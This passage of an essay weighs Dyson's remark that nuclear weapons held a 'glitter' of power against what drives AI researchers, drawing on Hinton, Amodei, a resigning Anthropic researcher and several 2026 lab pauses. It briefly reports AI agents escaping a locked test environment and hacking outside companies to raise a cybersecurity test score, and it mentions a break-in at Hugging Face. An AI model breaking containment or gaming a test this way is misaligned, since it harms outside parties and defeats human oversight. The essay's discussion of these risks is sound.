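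Milton's rule of punishing harm only afterwards could work for pamphlets in seventeenth-century England, but not for the accidents Joy feared, which nobody would survive. The moratorium does not fit the rule either, because the biologists acted before any damage. Kevin Finneran drew a better argument for Dyson's position from Dyson's work. In *Weapons and Hope*, a short 2003 piece in *Issues in Science and Technology* named after Dyson's book, he argued that nobody can predict early in a major scientific development how large the risks or benefits will be, so whoever decides what to relinquish is likely to choose badly. Dyson had raised the same doubt about foresight in his lectures on missile defence.

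The part of Dyson's reply most relevant to glitter is his brief comparison of physicists and biologists. He writes that well-known physicists had pushed the nuclear programmes ahead "with great enthusiasm", while biologists never pushed hard for biological weapons. Most biologists had nothing to do with such weapons, he says, and most of the few who did were opposed. He does not explain the difference. Perhaps germs offered nothing like the energy of the stars, or biologists felt closer to medicine. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that their reluctance had limits, since it needed biologists to staff it. Still, if Dyson was even roughly right, scientists are not equally drawn to every dangerous thing they could make, and Joy could not assume that geneticists or roboticists would feel about their work as physicists had felt about the bomb.

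Dyson also sees a motive other than glitter in *Prey*. He dismisses much of the novel's physics, calculating that a robot the size of a blood cell could barely fly fast enough to chase a snail, but he finds one character, Julia, entirely credible. Her company faces bankruptcy, and she pushes ahead with a risky technology because she cannot accept its failure. Her motive is much closer to the commercial pressure that Joy described than to anything in *The Day After Trinity*.

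The organizers had assigned Dyson his side, but he probably believed most of it, because two years later he was still writing in his own name that he opposed "this kind of censorship". He seems to have dropped the extreme part by then. His best examples are a moratorium and a treaty, and he had himself supported the 1963 test ban even though it ended his own spaceship project.

### Dyson on thinking machines

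Nearly all of Dyson's reply concerns biology. He says that nanotechnology had moved more slowly than Drexler expected and that nothing like a self-copying machine had appeared. He does not address Joy's concerns about intelligent machines, although Joy's fear had begun with them.

In 2015 the website Edge, which put one question a year to scientists and writers, asked what they thought about machines that think. Dyson (2015) answered in three sentences in *I Could Be Wrong*. He did not believe that such machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and that if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant.

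It is a good joke, but it means that Dyson had nothing to offer if he was wrong. He died before AI chatbots came into wide use. Anyone who applies the glitter remark to AI researchers is therefore extending it to a field where Dyson did not expect the dangerous thing to exist. He came closest to making the comparison himself in 2008, when he said Google reminded him of Los Alamos, but he was talking about how much fun people were having. His son George took the prospect more seriously. Joy's essay quotes George's book *Darwin Among the Machines*, in which George suspects that nature is on the side of the machines.

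### Which phrase AI researchers took up

Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known AI researcher to explain his work by reference to the bomb, borrowed from Oppenheimer. Much of modern AI rests on work that he did in Toronto in 2012 with two graduate students. He left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, but that he had stopped saying this by 2023.

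Hinton's paraphrase, as Metz gives it, leaves out the arguing that comes after the technical success, which makes the remark sound like permission. *Sweet Surrender*, a NextDraft newsletter item about Hinton's departure, quotes Oppenheimer's whole sentence, which describes people doing things in the wrong order. The full sentence also fits Hinton's career rather well, since he had his success and then began to argue. He told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, an excuse that would apply whether or not the work was sweet.

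Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" is quoted more often than Dyson's glitter remark in the debate over AI. Direct quotations of the remark are hard to find in published writing about AI from 2023 to 2026, and comparisons with the bomb usually refer to the Manhattan Project itself, as in Tallarita (2026), *Why would anyone build it?*, and Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026). One likely reason is that Oppenheimer's phrase is short and comes from the man who ran Los Alamos. Researchers can also apply it to themselves more easily, since it suggests good taste, while quoting Dyson means admitting to an illusion of power.

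Joy's essay has had more direct influence than the remark it quotes. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that builds the most capable AI models, took a section title from Joy and quoted his warning about extreme individuals in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei argues that the few people skilled enough to release a plague rarely want to, and that AI could give a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He read Joy's essay when it came out and says it affected him profoundly, but he rejects broad relinquishment. He wants companies to block dangerous requests and researchers to develop better defences against disease. He also wants governments to require transparency and, where the evidence justifies it, to impose stricter rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies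 more worth reading than the warnings.

Amodei agrees with Joy about the danger but rejects his main remedy, much as Dyson did, although Amodei, unlike Dyson, runs an AI company. He also calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it. He does not mention Dyson there, and may not have had him in mind, since the phrase is common. Just before this, he discusses the trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, which would attract people who had not come to it as scientists.

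## Whether the comparison between bomb builders and AI researchers holds

If AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, companies have reason enough to build it even if nobody finds it glittering. Dyson's remark therefore matters for AI only if the attraction makes a difference of its own. Someone who applies it to AI researchers has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Difficult work that gives people great power attracts scientists, whatever its purpose.
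2. This attraction helped to drive the bomb project.
3. AI researchers feel it too.
4. It affects what they build, even alongside money, rivalry and fear of competitors.
5. Researchers are therefore unreliable judges of whether to continue, and they have a responsibility to check their own judgement.

Dyson's life is good evidence that such work attracts scientists. A safe reactor and a spaceship driven by bombs both exhilarated him. But "whatever its purpose" overstates this. By Dyson's own account, most biologists had nothing to do with germ weapons, and Wilson gave up bomb work after Hiroshima. A safer claim is that many scientists will find such work attractive even when they have doubts about its purpose.

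### Why physicists built the bomb

Richard Rhodes, who wrote the history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, denies that the physicists gave up their moral independence for knowledge or power. "Here was no Faustian bargain," he writes in the foreword to the 25th-anniversary edition, which the legal scholar Tallarita quotes in his essay of November 2026. Rhodes attributes the idea to "movie directors and other naifs". He names nobody, but Dyson had used the phrase "Faustian bargain" in Else's film. Rhodes argues that not all the knowledge science produces is benevolent, and that the physicists had discovered something true about the world, a reaction older than the earth, which they could not have hidden from politicians and generals.

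This is a good answer to anyone who thinks physicists should never have discovered fission, but Dyson was complaining about what Oppenheimer did with the army's money and manpower several years later. Rhodes blurs the difference when he says that science had devised "the instruments and arrangements" to release the energy, because those arrangements included a secret weapons laboratory that people chose to set up.

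Tallarita searched Rhodes's book for reasons why scientists built something they knew could wipe out humanity. He calls his list partial and "probably defective". It begins with the belief that scientific breakthroughs are inevitable, followed by the fear that an enemy would build the bomb first, the bomb's value as a marker of national power, and the inability to believe that the worst could happen. None of these four reasons is that the scientists were attracted to the work.

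The fear was certainly real. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote that a bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they also wrote that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply would be a threat of the same kind. Chadwick does not sound as if the glitter attracted him. When he realized in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb, he started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he said that he did not think he had missed a night since.

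Fear of Germany explains why the work started, but not why it continued after Germany's defeat. The reason Rotblat then heard most often for staying was curiosity, so the attraction probably did more to keep the project going than to start it.

Tallarita's point about disbelief also offers a rival explanation for why people keep working on something dangerous, one that doesn't require them to feel any special attraction to it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy inside atoms "could destroy the earth if he chose", but he did not think it likely. Tallarita recognizes himself in this. In 2015 he read about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and found them plausible, but he has not changed his life in any meaningful way.

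### What AI researchers say about their motives

Hinton thinks curiosity drives researchers, while short-term profit drives the owners of the companies. He said researchers do not start out by asking what will become of humanity. They have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognize things in images or to make convincing videos (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

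Hinton's own career began that way. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said he came to AI because he had wanted since high school to understand how the brain works. He said he had "sort of failed" and that the technology was a side effect. Asked what a young researcher should do now, he recommended work on safety, but added that, as a matter of intellectual curiosity, it would be exciting to look for another idea as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He can apparently still feel the attraction of work whose results he fears, since an idea of that size would presumably bring superintelligence closer, and he puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity after superintelligence arrives at 10 to 20 per cent.

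Hinton describes the appeal of a puzzle, which is closer to Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" than to Dyson's "glitter". He does not mention a feeling of power.

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, gave a different account when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Tallarita says much the same of himself. At Anthropic, Coxon wrote, people do understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first, which he called "a hubristic gamble".

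The people Coxon describes trust themselves with a dangerous technology more than they trust their rivals, which is close to what Dyson meant by technical arrogance. Even if they are right about their rivals, they could be wrong to trust themselves.

This is weak evidence. Hinton left Google in 2023 and was generalizing about a field that has grown enormously since he entered it. Coxon was explaining in a few short posts why he had quit. Neither had surveyed anyone. People are also poor judges of their own motives, and an engineer who enjoys feeling powerful has an obvious reason to call that feeling curiosity.

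### If the work stopped being attractive

If AI researchers began to find their work dull, but their pay and the competition between companies stayed the same, development probably would not slow much at first. People do dull work for money, and the companies could pay more. They would lose some gifted people, along with the nights that others now choose to work, as Joy did when he was a student. This would probably hurt the search for new ideas more than routine engineering.

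If the work remained fascinating but the money and the rivals disappeared, researchers would still have ideas, but they could not pay for the data centres needed to train the largest models. Dyson's team was delighted with its spaceship, but the spaceship never flew. So money and competition currently seem to matter more to the pace of AI than the appeal of the work does.

Hinton told Zhao that 20 or 40 years ago, perhaps a hundred people in the world, including him and his colleagues, were working on such ideas. Few of them can have been in it for the money, and without their curiosity the companies would have had much less to invest in. Similarly, physicists studied the nucleus out of interest long before any government paid them to build a bomb.

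The attraction of the research may soon matter even less, if Coxon is right about how quickly AI will take over its own improvement. According to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026), he told technically minded students at Stanford in November that they had about a year to contribute at the leading companies before that happened. "After that, it's all politics for all of us," he said.

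A weakness of the thought experiment is that it treats competition as separate from attraction. The founder of an AI company may want to be first partly because he longs to be the one who does it. In that case, glitter helped create the competition that the experiment holds fixed. Glitter's effect on a few founders could then matter more than its effect on thousands of employees.

### Hinton's week or two

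Hinton told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later, so he does not feel very guilty. He also said that he had not been very aware of the risks and had expected AI to be mainly good, in areas such as healthcare and education. Knowing only what he knew then, he said, he would do the same again. Ignorance is the better of these excuses, but people at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can no longer use it.

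Being replaceable is too broad an excuse. If each of the hundred early researchers could say that AI would have come only a week or two later without him, nobody would be responsible for what they did together. Their joint effect could also be larger than the sum of their separate delays. At ten days each, a hundred delays come to less than three years. The field could easily have replaced a few people, but if all hundred had stayed away, nobody would have been left to have the ideas, and the delay could have been much longer.

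A person can also be to blame for taking part in something that would have happened anyway. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang could have found another driver. But someone who is easy to replace achieves less by quitting, which weakens the case for giving up a career when doing so would change nothing.

The excuse is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning that Coxon described at Anthropic. A researcher cannot easily claim both that AI will arrive just as fast without her and that the world needs her there to make it safe. Both claims could be true if safety researchers were much harder to replace than other researchers. But that would justify only the work of safety researchers, and Coxon's job was to train models.

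### People who left and companies that paused

Some people did resist in 2026. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, then left Anthropic too. Philbrick (2026) recalled in a Slate newsletter that an Anthropic safety researcher had quit earlier in the year, arguing that the "world is in peril".

Many more people kept their jobs and asked for the means to slow down. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Signing a letter that one's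 employer endorses takes little courage, and the signers did not promise to stop anything. Thompson (2026) complains in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that most of them went back to building more powerful AI and announcing their progress in an almost boastful tone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), went further than the letter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. But Hubinger stayed at the company.

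A prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), explains this more simply than glitter does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. People in that position continue even if they hate the work, so the fact that they continue is almost no evidence of whether they find it irresistible. It would be a better test if the companies agreed to slow down together and could reliably check on one another. If researchers then looked for ways around the agreement, rivalry would be a much weaker explanation. Dyson faced a similar choice in 1963 and supported the test ban.

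Companies have also paused on their own. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. But Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models, according to a caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

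People who run AI companies can therefore postpone something they want to do, though it is less clear that this achieves much. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is less than the week or two that Hinton thinks the whole field would have lost without him. Both estimates are rough and they measure different things, but in each case one party can do little alone.

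Employees may have more influence as a group. Coxon told his Stanford audience that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" because they want to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He meant it as an accusation, but it also suggests that the staff have influence, because a company would not bother to appease people it could easily replace.

### A weapon and a commercial product

Joy had already listed differences that make new technologies harder to contain than the bomb. Other differences affect how well the comparison explains what researchers do.

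A bomb is meant to destroy, so people look for a special reason why a decent person would enjoy building one, and Dyson's remark about glitter gives one. AI has many ordinary uses, so wanting to cure diseases or sell software is enough to explain why a researcher chose the work. Her good intentions don't make the work safe, and they make an attraction to power much harder to detect.

The two cases also differ in when harm might occur. The Los Alamos scientists could tell themselves that the president would decide whether to use the bomb, and Rotblat thought most of them were content with that. An AI researcher who fears losing control of a system cannot pass the decision on so easily, because the danger may begin during training. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". In his view, nobody should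 launch such a gamble from a private company's internal chat. If the danger is as he describes, AI researchers bear more direct responsibility than the physicists did.

AI researchers also have no equivalent of the Trinity test. The curious physicists at Los Alamos wanted to postpone the argument about using the bomb until after the test, which at least had a date. AI companies build one model after another, so people there can put off the argument every time.

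On the other hand, AI researchers can speak more freely than the bomb builders could. Rotblat had to leave without telling his colleagues why, whereas Coxon published his reasons on the day he resigned. According to Thompson, his post got more than 100 million views within 24 hours, and dozens of politicians called for new AI safety rules.

### Critics of the people giving the warnings

The science writer Philip Ball rejects the idea that AI resembles the bomb in its power to destroy. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), he argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could wipe out humanity. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations most people cannot understand, and that AI seems so dangerous because it is supposed to be the product of their genius. He adds that journalists who reported Coxon's and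 Hubinger's warnings assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

Ball's criticism is close to Dyson's. If Ball is right, AI researchers have the illusion of power that Dyson described, and their warnings of extinction are a symptom of it.

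Coxon had anticipated part of this. He wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives often sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill all humans. But Ball can accept that they are sincere, since he thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. A stronger reply is that people outside the companies gave the same warning. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking. In the break-in at Hugging Face, real systems also did something their makers had not authorized. This makes the fear of losing control harder to dismiss as a story, though it is far from proof that AI will cause human extinction.

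Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, raises a different suspicion in *Strange Stability*, his book about the Cold War. According to Matias (2026), Wilson describes experts who advised the government and campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Wilson calls their position the "doctrine of development without deployment". Two of these experts, Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin, set an example for later independent scientists with an article in Scientific American against a missile defence system. Wilson says their first draft supported the system and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

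Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, sees parallels with AI in technologists who argue that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, and in insiders who mildly criticize an industry while profiting from it. He wonders whether well-funded, prominent figures who tell frightening stories about future AI want something like the military-industrial complex and its job security.

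This history suggests money and influence, rather than glitter, as a motive for warning against a technology while developing it. But it fits AI only in part. Wilson's physicists kept their contracts quiet, while everyone knows that Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and Coxon gave up his job. A financial interest also doesn't make a warning false. Whether Bethe and Garwin's objections to missile defence were right didn't depend on who was paying them. Matias admits that independent scientists like himself are also making a financial argument when they call for independent evaluation of AI.

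### Who should check the researchers' judgement

Researchers who are attracted to power might play down a danger so that they can continue their work, or exaggerate it because it makes the work seem important. An outsider who knows only that they feel the attraction cannot tell which way to correct their judgement of the danger.

However, AI researchers' salaries and fear of rivals are reason enough to doubt whether they should decide if AI research continues, even without proof that they feel the attraction Dyson called glitter. The attraction would matter mainly because the bias would remain even if the financial interest were removed. A university researcher with no stake in any company might still want to see the next model built.

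Researchers also probably cannot check their own judgement, since they would be using the same judgement to do it. The biologists who stopped their gene-splicing experiments had colleagues around the world to argue with and published guidelines to follow. Coxon would have governments do the checking. According to Grayson, he proposed limiting training to 5 per cent of AI computation, with an international body to monitor the chips, and said that protest inside companies was less effective than organizing nationally. But governments would need experts to tell them what to measure, and Wilson's history shows how hard it can be to find experts without a stake in the answer.

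A December 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams draws a more hopeful lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. Coxon's case partly supports this. Anthropic could presumably find someone else to train its models, but that person could not have given Coxon's warning. Two months after he resigned, though, Coxon said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".
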